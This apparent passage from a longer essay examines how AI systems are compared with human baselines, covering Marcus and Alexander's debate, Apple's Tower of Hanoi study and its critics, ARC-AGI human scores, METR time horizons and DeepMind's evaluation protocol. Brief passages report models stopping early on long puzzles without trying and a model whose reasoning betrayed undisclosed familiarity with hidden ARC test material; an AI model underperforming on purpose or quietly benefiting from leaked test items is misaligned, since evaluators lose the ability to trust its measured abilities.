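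The child got more than a quarter of these questions wrong, yet she surely has some understanding of the world. Her case is enough to show that such an error rate can't by itself prove that understanding is absent.

One child's score supports few other conclusions. It doesn't show how five-year-olds do on average, and the ten-point gap could easily have been different with another child or on another day. The percentages also don't show whether she and GPT-3 made the same kind of mistake, which was Marcus's point. Nor does her score support the claim that GPT-3 matched an adult. Adults would presumably have got nearly all of these questions right, so GPT-3's 37% error rate was strong evidence against that claim. However, Marcus was looking for questions that GPT would fail, so his list was probably harder for the model than a random selection would have been.

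Alexander's other comparison is with Uzbek peasants whom the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria asked reasoning questions. (Alexander quotes the interviews second-hand and lightly edited.) Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man said that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. Luria told another man that there are no camels in Germany and asked whether there were camels in a particular German city. The man answered that a large city should have camels.

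Alexander concludes that people build abstract logic out of a weaker inborn ability, perhaps a kind of pattern-matching, if they grow up in a culture that practises logic and concentrate hard enough. He gives close to even odds that larger networks would develop the same ability.

The interviews show that competent adults can fail a question that looks trivial to anyone who has been to school. It's less clear that these men couldn't do the logic. The first man added that he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear there, which is a sensible rule about evidence. When Luria pressed the point about camels, the answer was that a village probably wouldn't have room for them. The men seem to have been answering a question about the real world, whereas Luria wanted them to accept his premises and reason from them. A few interviews can't settle whether the men were unable to do the logic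 or were answering a different question, or how they would have done after a week of practice.

Luria's peasants had little experience of questions like his, but GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the internet, including a great many school exercises, so unfamiliarity excuses its failures less easily. In formalization, an accomplished mathematician who has never used Lean is in much the same position as the peasants, but a model trained on Lean's entire library is not.

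### Easy tasks or hard ones?

If failing a task that most people also fail is such weak evidence against human-level ability, one solution is to test machines only on what people find easy. Ernest Davis (2016) proposes a version of this in *How to Write Science Questions that Are Easy for People and Hard for Computers*. He argues that school exams are meant to be hard for people, so they often leave out what is easy for people and hard for computers. For example, examiners don't ask whether a person can be in two places at once, because every candidate would answer correctly. Davis suggests writing multiple-choice questions by hand, at the level of a nine- or ten-year-old, about things like time, causes, the human body and impossible or pointless scenarios. For high-school students, he suggests questions that connect scientific theory with what happens in a laboratory or in ordinary life.

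François Chollet had a similar aim when he created ARC. He wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge that he considers close to innate, such as knowing that objects persist or recognizing that one group is larger than another or that a shape is symmetrical. As Mitchell notes, psychologists dispute whether this knowledge is innate, but nearly everybody has it. The puzzles don't require any particular schooling, so a lack of schooling should excuse failure much less here than it does for Luria's peasants.

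Likelihood ratios give the strongest reason for this approach. If 1% of ordinary adults and half of all machines below their level fail an easy question, then a failure counts 50 to 1 against the claim that a machine matches an ordinary adult. A failure on the Lean formalization task counts only 1.01 to 1 against it.

However, a pass on the same question favours the machine by only about 2 to 1, because half of the weaker machines also pass. Easy tests are therefore good at exposing machines that fall short of human-level ability but poor at showing that a machine has reached it. They can also become outdated quickly. Soon after ARC's 2024 contest, an early version of o3 scored 87.5% on a new set of a hundred puzzles, at an estimated cost of close to $5,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize has since released ARC-AGI-2, which it also tested on people, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. If designers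 keep only the questions that computers currently fail, machines will score badly whatever their overall ability, so the test can reveal gaps but its average score will be misleading.

On hard tasks, a success is more informative than a failure. If 1% of ordinary adults can formalize a proof, but only 0.1% of machines below their level can, a success favours human-level ability by 10 to 1. (A program built only to write Lean would be an exception.) More importantly, hard tasks are needed to support claims about matching experts. Answering easy questions about bears and camels, however well, couldn't establish that a machine matches research mathematicians. Hard tasks also test the ability to learn a difficult skill over months, which easy tasks leave out and which is a large part of what makes people's intelligence general. Many people who can't use a proof assistant today could learn to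 with months of instruction.

Buckner is wary of tests like this. He thinks critics tend to respond to each success by moving the bar closer to the upper limits of human performance, and possibly beyond them. He also argues that AI researchers who started with the pinnacles of human achievement repeatedly ended up with fragile programs that could do only one thing. The first complaint is fair when somebody raises the bar after a machine has cleared it, but weaker when bettors write down the hard task years in advance, as Marcus did.

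Davis has proposed both kinds of test. He wrote an article on easy science questions and, six years later, helped Marcus draw up the list for Musk. These are consistent as long as failing the film task counts as evidence against matching ordinary adults, while failing the proof task counts only as evidence against matching people who can formalize proofs.

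## What does the comparison with arithmetic show?

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes an imitation game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered the objection that machines never make mistakes, so the interrogator could set some sums and the machine "would be unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would give some wrong answers on purpose. He also noted that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

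Seventy years later, critics were complaining that language models got sums wrong. It may seem strange that a program running on a computer can be bad at arithmetic, but Turing drew a distinction that explains it. A machine makes an "error of functioning" when a fault stops it from working as its designers intended, and an "error of conclusion" when it works as intended and still produces something false. The chips that run a language model can do billions of multiplications without a fault while the model writes that 17 × 24 is 418. (It's 408.)

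In debates about AGI, people use arithmetic to support three claims that are easy to confuse: human errors don't excuse a machine's errors, a task that is hard for people can be easy for machines, and a system with a calculator doesn't need to do sums itself. All three are more or less true of arithmetic. Whether they also hold for formalization and drawing depends on premises that people rarely state.

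### Is human error an excuse?

Marcus discussed arithmetic in a 2022 note to *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, his answer to Alexander's essay about the five-year-old and Luria's peasants. He contrasted the view that the whole point of AGI is to mimic people exactly with the view he prefers, that an AGI should do better than people in some of the areas where they are particularly flawed. He wrote that people are lousy at arithmetic, but that nobody should be able to declare that they have made an AGI by building a machine that makes arithmetic errors.

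Marcus's remark is hard to disagree with, since a broken calculator, like people, gets sums wrong. But Alexander hadn't presented GPT-3's errors as an achievement. He had used human errors to argue that a machine's errors don't prove it lacks an ability, and Marcus's remark doesn't refute that argument.

To conclude from a machine's arithmetic errors that it isn't an AGI, we need two more premises. One is that engineers can build machines that don't make such errors, which is obviously true. The other is that an AGI has to beat people wherever some machine already does. This second premise is a choice of definition, and it bases the standard on what other machines can do, not on human ability. A plausible view between Marcus's two is that a machine qualifies as an AGI if it's as capable as people overall, whatever its particular weaknesses.

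Only the premise about what engineers can build doesn't carry over from arithmetic. In 2022 nobody had a machine that could formalize arbitrary published proofs or reliably draw accurate pictures from complicated descriptions. Marcus could point to existing machines that did arithmetic perfectly, but not to any that did the proof task on his own list that well.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

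In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the human brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. He says evolution typically produces complicated designs, even when simple ones would work almost as well for human purposes.

In the discussion of this post, another participant questioned Kokotajlo's description of a task as hard. The participant agreed that people didn't do it very well, but pointed out that people don't do arithmetic very well either, while calculators do. Kokotajlo answered that by "hard" he meant difficult to get AIs to do well. He imagined ordering all the tasks we can get AIs to do by difficulty. Somewhere in that order is the easiest task that would transform the world, and he argued that AIs must be getting closer to it as they succeed at harder tasks. He thought that if an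 AI trained only to predict internet text did well on every benchmark, that would be a sign that AIs were close to this task.

The other participant had a good point, because the share of people who fail a task measures how hard it is for people. Calculators show that this can be a poor predictor of what is hard for machines. Kokotajlo's kind of difficulty is more relevant to forecasting AI, but tasks probably can't all be ranked on a single scale. Machines could multiply centuries before they could play chess, but narrow successes like these brought them hardly any closer to discussing a novel. Kokotajlo partly addresses this problem by requiring that the AI hasn't trained for the benchmarks.

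The best-known observation of this kind came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in the 1980s that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. We find seeing easy and long division hard because much of the brain handles vision and almost none of it evolved for division.

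Moravec's paradox described the programs of its time, and language models have partly reversed it. They write fluent prose, which computers couldn't do for decades, but they can get wrong a long multiplication that a mechanical calculator would get right. Which tasks are easy for a machine therefore depends on the machine. A network that learned from human writing might share some human weaknesses, and it might easily do some tasks that people find tedious. So we can't infer that a language model should be good at arithmetic because calculators are, or bad at formalization because people struggle with Lean.

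### Using a calculator

The argument about calculators is roughly that only the whole system's answer matters. If the system can get the right answer by calling a calculator, then on this argument it doesn't matter how well the language model inside it does arithmetic.

This argument assumes that the system will use the calculator properly. Someone splitting a restaurant bill with a calculator still has to know which numbers to divide. If a system has a calculator but multiplies without it and gets the wrong answer, the error counts against the system. The argument also assumes that the test measures whether answers are right. A school exam that bans calculators usually tests whether the pupil understands the method.

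Even when both assumptions hold, a calculator gives a machine no special advantage, because people can use one too. The fair comparison is then with people who have the same tools.

### Apple and the Tower of Hanoi

All three arguments came up in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of reasoning models. The study used four puzzles that could be made harder by adding pieces. The Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention. The player must move a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. The player can move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

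The puzzle has a known solution. To move n discs to the third peg, a player moves the top n − 1 to the middle peg, then the largest disc to the third peg, and then the n − 1 discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1.

The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts per puzzle at each size. The models had to list every move and couldn't run code. A simulator checked whether each move was legal and whether the discs ended up in the right place. Solutions that were longer than necessary still counted as correct.

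Claude was almost perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 18.2% with eight discs and collapsed at nine. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came at about move 40. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles got hard enough, although they had plenty of room left to write more. When the researchers included the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, accuracy collapsed at about the same point. They concluded that the models lacked generalizable problem-solving ability.

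Marcus welcomed the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, but he admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight discs. He answered that this is why we invented computers and calculators. He wants an AGI to combine human adaptability with the reliability of machines. He repeated the point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, where he wrote that "we have every right to expect machines to do things we can't", as we do with cars and calculators.

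It is reasonable to demand this of a product, and unlike with formalization, Marcus can point to existing programs that solve the puzzle without errors. But in making this demand, he in effect concedes that the failures don't show that the models are worse than people. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the Apple study, made a different argument in a message that Marcus quotes. He said the team wasn't claiming that people have no limits, and that the evidence that the models weren't reasoning logically was how they failed, especially that giving them the procedure didn't help. This argument is about competence, so it doesn't depend on Marcus's higher standard. It isn't conclusive, though, because someone can understand a procedure and still lose their place when writing out 255 steps.

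Nobody in this dispute had a human baseline. Shojaee and colleagues tested only models, and Marcus gave no source for how often people fail with eight discs. He said that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the puzzle with practice, but a child usually plays with real discs and can see where they are after every move. Writing out all 255 moves without a mistake is a different task, and many adults would probably fail it.

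Marcus also argued that lack of memory explains why people fail, but not why a language model with gigabytes of memory does. Those gigabytes mostly hold what the model learned in training, not the current position of the discs. Still, the models could write up to 64,000 tokens (chunks of text, often shorter than a word), enough to note the position after each of 255 moves.

### Objections to the Apple study

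Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the study had measured limits on output instead of limits on reasoning. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) At about ten tokens per move, 12 discs take roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 discs take 82,000, so no model with a limit of 64,000 could list the moves for 13. Failures with more than 12 discs are therefore not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed the results for those sizes.

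But the list of moves for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, as Marcus pointed out, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limits. Lawsen's explanation is that the models chose to stop early. There is some evidence for this, since one model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list, but not the illegal moves that models in the Apple study also made.

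Two later experiments suggest that output limits are a poor explanation for failures at around eight discs. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still ran into trouble at around eight discs. Two copies of the model solving the puzzle in conversation did worse, struggling from four discs on and often making legal moves back and forth indefinitely. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for a complete solution, and no answer reached that limit. It concludes that token limits weren't the main constraint.

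Lawsen's other objection was more damaging. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the study included such puzzles and marked the models wrong on them. A perfect reasoner would also have scored zero on these puzzles, so the models' failures were not evidence of poor reasoning.

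Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger puzzles and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so part of their result stands. But the length of a solution is not the only thing that makes a puzzle hard. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept to puzzles that have solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, in up to 200 moves. It had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

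Other critics thought that the models might not have tried. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, collected several of these objections, including one from someone who had rerun the Hanoi test. This person found that above about seven discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the procedure and wrote out the moves without reasoning through them. Mowshowitz also discussed an argument for the other side, that anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the puzzle, so a model that can't solve it can't carry out the steps. He replied that not doing something on a particular test doesn't show that you can't do it. Another problem with the argument is that "reliably" can mean very different things for 31 steps and for 1,023.

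### How small errors add up

Suppose that a solver gets each move right with probability p, and that one wrong move ruins the solution. The chance of a perfect run of M moves is then p multiplied by itself M times:

P(perfect run) = pᴹ

With ten discs, the number of moves M is 1,023. A solver that is 99.9% accurate per move has a 0.999¹⁰²³ chance of a perfect run, or about 36%. At 99.99% accuracy per move, the chance is about 90%.

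| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

A person who made one slip per thousand written moves would seem very careful, but unless they checked their work, they would still fail at ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, almost two times in three. The Tower of Hanoi is unusually prone to this problem because its solutions get longer so quickly as discs are added. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) compares how fast solutions grow in the same four puzzles. Swapping ten red checkers with ten blue ones takes (10 + 1)² − 1 = 120 moves, and the number of moves in the block-stacking puzzle is roughly proportional to the number of blocks.

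Critics of the Apple study used this kind of calculation to argue that failure was inevitable. Failure is inevitable on a large enough puzzle, but the calculation doesn't fit the Apple results very well. If "almost perfect" with five discs means 95%, and Claude's accuracy per move had stayed the same, it should have solved eight discs about 66% of the time. Marcus notes that it could hardly do so at all, so it must have been making more errors per move on the larger puzzles. The errors also didn't come at a steady rate. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

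This is a point in favour of Shojaee and colleagues, since somebody who follows a procedure properly shouldn't get worse at the early steps just because more steps follow. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 without the randomness that models normally use in picking each word, and it still collapsed, so bad luck doesn't explain it. The models might have stopped working carefully once a puzzle looked long, which would also be a fault, but a different one from being unable to reason.

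### What happened with code and with later models

Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a function that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. Listing all 32,767 moves would take around 330,000 tokens. The models did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Readers of Marcus's essay reported similar successes with chatbots. One got a correct solution and code for eight discs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another got a solution for nine discs with an animation, but only at off-peak times.

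Shojaee and colleagues replied that the code for this puzzle is probably in the models' training data, so reproducing it reveals little about reasoning. Marcus agreed, and compared using code here to using software in a maths exam meant to test understanding of integration. He also took the models' success as support for his long-held view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic tools such as code.

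Writing well-known code is weak evidence of understanding, and a puzzle with newly invented rules would be a better test. But if the question is whether a system is as capable as a person, it's odd to ban code. A programmer who had to produce 32,767 moves would write a program, and we'd consider one who worked them out by hand less competent.

Without code, models still had difficulty in 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of nine puzzles that lists GPT-5 Pro among its models, reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of the discs. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write out the position after every move, which separates errors in choosing a move from errors in recording its result. Both studies predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show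 how many discs the newest models can manage.

The most impressive result came from changing the system around the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request for every move, so the model sees only what it needs for that step. It discards answers that show signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, and repeats the request until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the vote picks the right one is

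P(right move) = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per answer, a model working alone has essentially no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If each move is instead decided by a vote that the winning answer must lead by three, the chance of a perfect run is about 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Small models without special training in reasoning were good enough for this.

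Meyerson and colleagues say that writing code wouldn't have served their purpose, which was to study how to carry out very long tasks. The model didn't write a program, but ordinary software split up the task, counted the votes and kept the record. Whether this counts as the model solving the puzzle depends on whether we're assessing the model or the system. Either way, the result shows that a model can be very good at each step and still often fail over a long run.

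### Where the comparison breaks down

Arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi each have a known procedure that always works, and their answers can be checked with certainty. If a machine gets a sum wrong, we know it could have followed the procedure, and anyone with a calculator can confirm the error. This is why "calculators can do it" is such a strong reply to "people make mistakes too".

Formalization has no such procedure. Mathematicians leave out steps they consider obvious, and whoever formalizes the proof has to fill them in. Finding a missing step may be trivial or take days. Turing cites Gödel's theorem that any consistent, sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, so no set of rules for finding proofs could settle every question. Formalizing a published proof is much easier than that, because somebody has already found the argument,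 but there is still no fixed procedure for translating it.

On the other hand, Lean provides a check that is nearly as good as a calculator's. It works like a referee who immediately rejects every illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi. The solver can try again, so errors don't add up in the same way. Without a checker, someone who wrote Alpöge's 17 million lines with 99.99% accuracy would make about 1,700 mistakes.

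Lean can't check whether the formal statement is faithful, though. For example, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a paper takes 20 pages to prove that some difference a − b is never negative. If someone carelessly declares a and b to be natural numbers and uses ordinary Lean subtraction, Lean will accept a one-line proof. It would accept the same proof even if the paper's claim were false. To notice the problem, someone has to know what the author meant and how Lean defines subtraction.

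Errors of this kind do add up, because nothing rejects them. Marcus and Brundage require a system to get all twenty papers right. If it stated each paper's results faithfully 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all twenty right only about 36% of the time, even if Lean accepted every proof. Voting wouldn't necessarily help, because MAKER's method needs the right answer to be the most common one. If 60% of attempts misread a definition in the same way, requiring a three-vote lead would reduce the chance of choosing the right reading from 40% to about 23%.

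Pictures are even less like arithmetic. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators could check every step perfectly, and that this may not be possible in less structured areas. A program can count the cubes in a simple scene and compare their colours with the prompt, but it may miscount when one cube is half hidden. For a prompt like "a tired waiter standing to the left of a customer who is pretending not to see him", checking the picture means judging whether the waiter looks tired, whether the customer is pretending, and whose left the prompt means. People can disagree about all of these, so for many prompts a picture can't be checked the way a sum can be checked with a calculator.

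## Which people, and under what conditions?

A human baseline depends heavily on who takes the test. For a task like formalizing proofs, researchers could test a representative sample of adults, people trained in the task, the best individual they can find, or a team.

The choice of people matters even when all of them are trained. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI with two human averages from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. One is the average score of all contestants, and the other is the average score of the gold medallists, who are roughly the top twelfth. An AI that scored between the two would beat the average contestant but not the average gold medallist.

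### Human scores on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize tested its second set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on members of the public. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that 407 people made 13,405 attempts at candidate grids, and 62% of those attempts succeeded. ARC Prize then kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, wholly or in part, within two attempts. On the final puzzles, people solved 66% of the grids they attempted. That figure gives more weight to puzzles that more people attempted, while averaging the success rates for each puzzle gives 75%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the average human score as 60%.

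Suppose a machine gets 70%. Whether it beats people depends on which of these figures we use:

| Human score | Value | Machine with 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported by Epoch AI | 60% | ahead |
| All attempts at the final puzzles, pooled | 66% | ahead |
| Success rate per puzzle, averaged | 75% | behind |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | behind |

The 100% is a team score. ARC Prize says that about nine or ten people attempted each puzzle on average, and a puzzle counted as solved if at least two of them succeeded. The score was also bound to be 100%, because ARC Prize had discarded the puzzles that fewer than two people solved.

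Team scores like this rise with team size. If each person independently has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of ten people solves it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the original ARC puzzles, had about ten people recruited online try each one. At least one person solved 98.8% of the puzzles, and the researchers expected more people or more attempts to raise that figure.

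The panel's result is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, which is mainly what ARC Prize wants to establish, but no one person reached that level. A fair comparison with the panel would use ten AI systems and give credit for a puzzle whenever two of them solve it.

The ARC-AGI-2 study gives little evidence of how well the best individual can do, because an average session covered only about 26 grids and each evaluation set has 120 puzzles. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original ARC.

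For its next test, the games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize changed its mind about which individual to use. A machine's score on each level of a game depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 used to be the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it is now the median player, to reflect more typical play. If the second-best player needs 10 actions to complete a level, the median player 15 and the machine 20, this change raises the machine's score on that level from 25% to 56%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) specifies that ten people try each game and that only those who complete a level are ranked on it, so the median is more demanding than it sounds. If five people complete a level, the median player is the third best of ten.

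### What a baseline should report

Many published baselines give readers too little information to make distinctions like these. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines from studies of AI models and concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support the common claim that a model is "super-human". The paper includes a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline.

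Romero and colleagues list three of the pervasive faults that reviews of human baselines have found: samples that are small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no statement of how uncertain the results are. A small sample can give a result far from the true rate. If 60% of the public can solve a puzzle and researchers test ten people, anything from three to nine successes would be unsurprising.

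*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers much of what a reader needs to know about a human baseline. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how they scored, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference.

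*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, treats a rigorous human comparison as necessary but not sufficient. Even with a perfect human baseline, a study can mislead if it tests an outdated model, a weaker model from the same family, or a good model with poor settings.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more systematic way to compare machines with people. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would first test a machine on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that the machine hasn't seen and that an independent party has checked. They would then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, examples, response format and access to tools.

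Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want to sample widely, but they set this minimum because they also want to know how machines will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people get from formal education.

Finally, the researchers would calculate what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms on each faculty. A machine below the median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness. On each of the ten faculties, a machine above the median would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues considered asking machines to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They also warn that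 even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

This protocol is a big improvement on comparing a machine with an unspecified "human", because it specifies which people are tested and anyone who prefers a different group can say so. It also gives people and models identical instructions, which would have prevented the dispute over nested sentences, where the people had practised and the models hadn't.

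### When nearly everyone scores zero

Percentiles work badly for tasks that hardly anyone can do. Suppose researchers ask 200 adults to formalize 20 proofs each. The 198 who have never used a proof assistant formalize nothing, while the other two know Lean and formalize all 20. A machine that formalizes one of the 20 proofs outranks 99% of the people, even though it fails 95% of the time.

A machine that formalizes no proofs outranks nobody in the sample. If it formalizes one, it outranks exactly 99% of the sample, and formalizing 18 more doesn't change its rank.

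It would be better to recruit 30 Lean users directly than to test a larger sample of adults. If 1% of adults know Lean, researchers would have to test about 3,000 people to find 30 who do, and nearly all the testing would only confirm that people who haven't learned Lean can't use it.

The DeepMind protocol reduces the problem by combining many tasks of varying difficulty into one score for each faculty. Formalization would then be a small part of a score for reasoning or problem solving, and people's scores on the other tasks would vary. That's sensible for measuring general ability, but it doesn't provide a useful human baseline for formalization itself.

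### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues propose to replace percentiles with a scale that keeps going where few people succeed. Their method has five steps.

1. They collect test questions for which they know how often people answered correctly. These come from two international school assessments, PISA and TIMSS, and from three other collections, which include reasoning tests.
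2. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as attention or quantitative reasoning, on a scale that starts at 0.
3. Language models estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly. They start from the success rate of the people who took the test and adjust it for differences in age, schooling, health, language and so on.
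4. The researchers convert this share, p, into a level of difficulty, L = −log(p), with logarithms to some base B. If B is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3.
5. To check the estimates, they give the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and ask them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test.

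The base is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. Romero and colleagues initially assumed a base of 10 for every ability, but from their data they estimate about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. For comprehension the base is close to 1, which means that questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people.

The results of the check were mixed. On one set of reasoning questions, the language models' predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while the subgroup's own success rate was off by about 7. On TIMSS, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. So the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on the more varied test. Predicting how the rest of a test's participants will perform is also much easier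 than predicting how the whole world would.

For formalization, the scale would at least distinguish a task that one adult in a hundred can do from one that only one in a million can do, which a sample of 200 can't. But the estimate requires some observed successes. If nobody in a sample of 200 succeeds, the true rate could be anything up to about 1.5%, so the task could be anywhere above level 1.8.

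A bigger problem is that the scale measures how rare an ability is, not how hard it is to acquire. Fewer than a million people speak Welsh, so only about one person in 10,000 could translate a simple Welsh sentence into English. With a base of 10, that puts the task around level 4, although a bilingual ten-year-old in Wales could do the translation easily. Tasks in Lean may also get a high level partly because few people have learned it, and we couldn't tell from the level how much that contributes.

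### Measuring how long an expert takes

Another solution is to measure how much time or money a trained person needs to do the task. People who can't do it have no completion time, so they don't affect the result. If a Lean expert would take 40 hours to formalize a proof at $100 an hour, a machine that formalizes it has done 40 hours, or $4,000, of expert work, however few adults could do the same.

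METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses human time in this way. It pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who complete it successfully. If two people succeed, in two and eight hours, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. METR then fits a curve that relates an AI's chance of success to task length. The AI's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

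A machine that formalized one proof in 20 would rank at the 99th percentile of adults, but its time horizon would be only minutes if its one success was a proof that takes an expert ten minutes and it failed on everything longer.

Experts' time is expensive, so expert baselines are scarcest for the longest tasks. METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In January, its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. METR corrected a mistake in March that affected its measurements. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Formalizing a research paper could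 easily take longer than 16 hours.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Counting only successful attempts also biases human times downward. *Think Fast* (2026), which also measures time horizons, collected 733 human attempts, of which 67.5% succeeded, and used only the successful ones to set its times. Suppose three experts try to formalize a proof. One finishes in ten hours and the others give up after 30 hours each. The recorded time is ten hours, but the one success took 70 hours of expert work. METR thinks its own times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about the background to a task than people who do similar work in their jobs. Both biases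 may be present, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

### What would equal conditions be?

Even when two groups take the same test, differences in training, time, pay, number of attempts or tools can give one group an advantage. A fair comparison sometimes requires giving the groups different conditions.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize wanted both people and machines to be untrained. The people had never seen the games, and the official leaderboard is meant to exclude systems specially prepared for them. This is hard to enforce, because a model may have practised without anyone saying so. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier grid puzzles, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or which colours the numbers stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. For puzzles like these, equal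 training means that neither side has practised on similar ones, so the puzzles have to stay secret.

For formalization, a model that has learned from existing Lean code should be compared with people who have already learned Lean and have formalized other proofs. Neither the model nor the people should have seen a formal version of the test proof. It would also be fair to give people a little time to get used to the test. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) started its participants on two very simple tasks with unlimited attempts so they could learn the interface.

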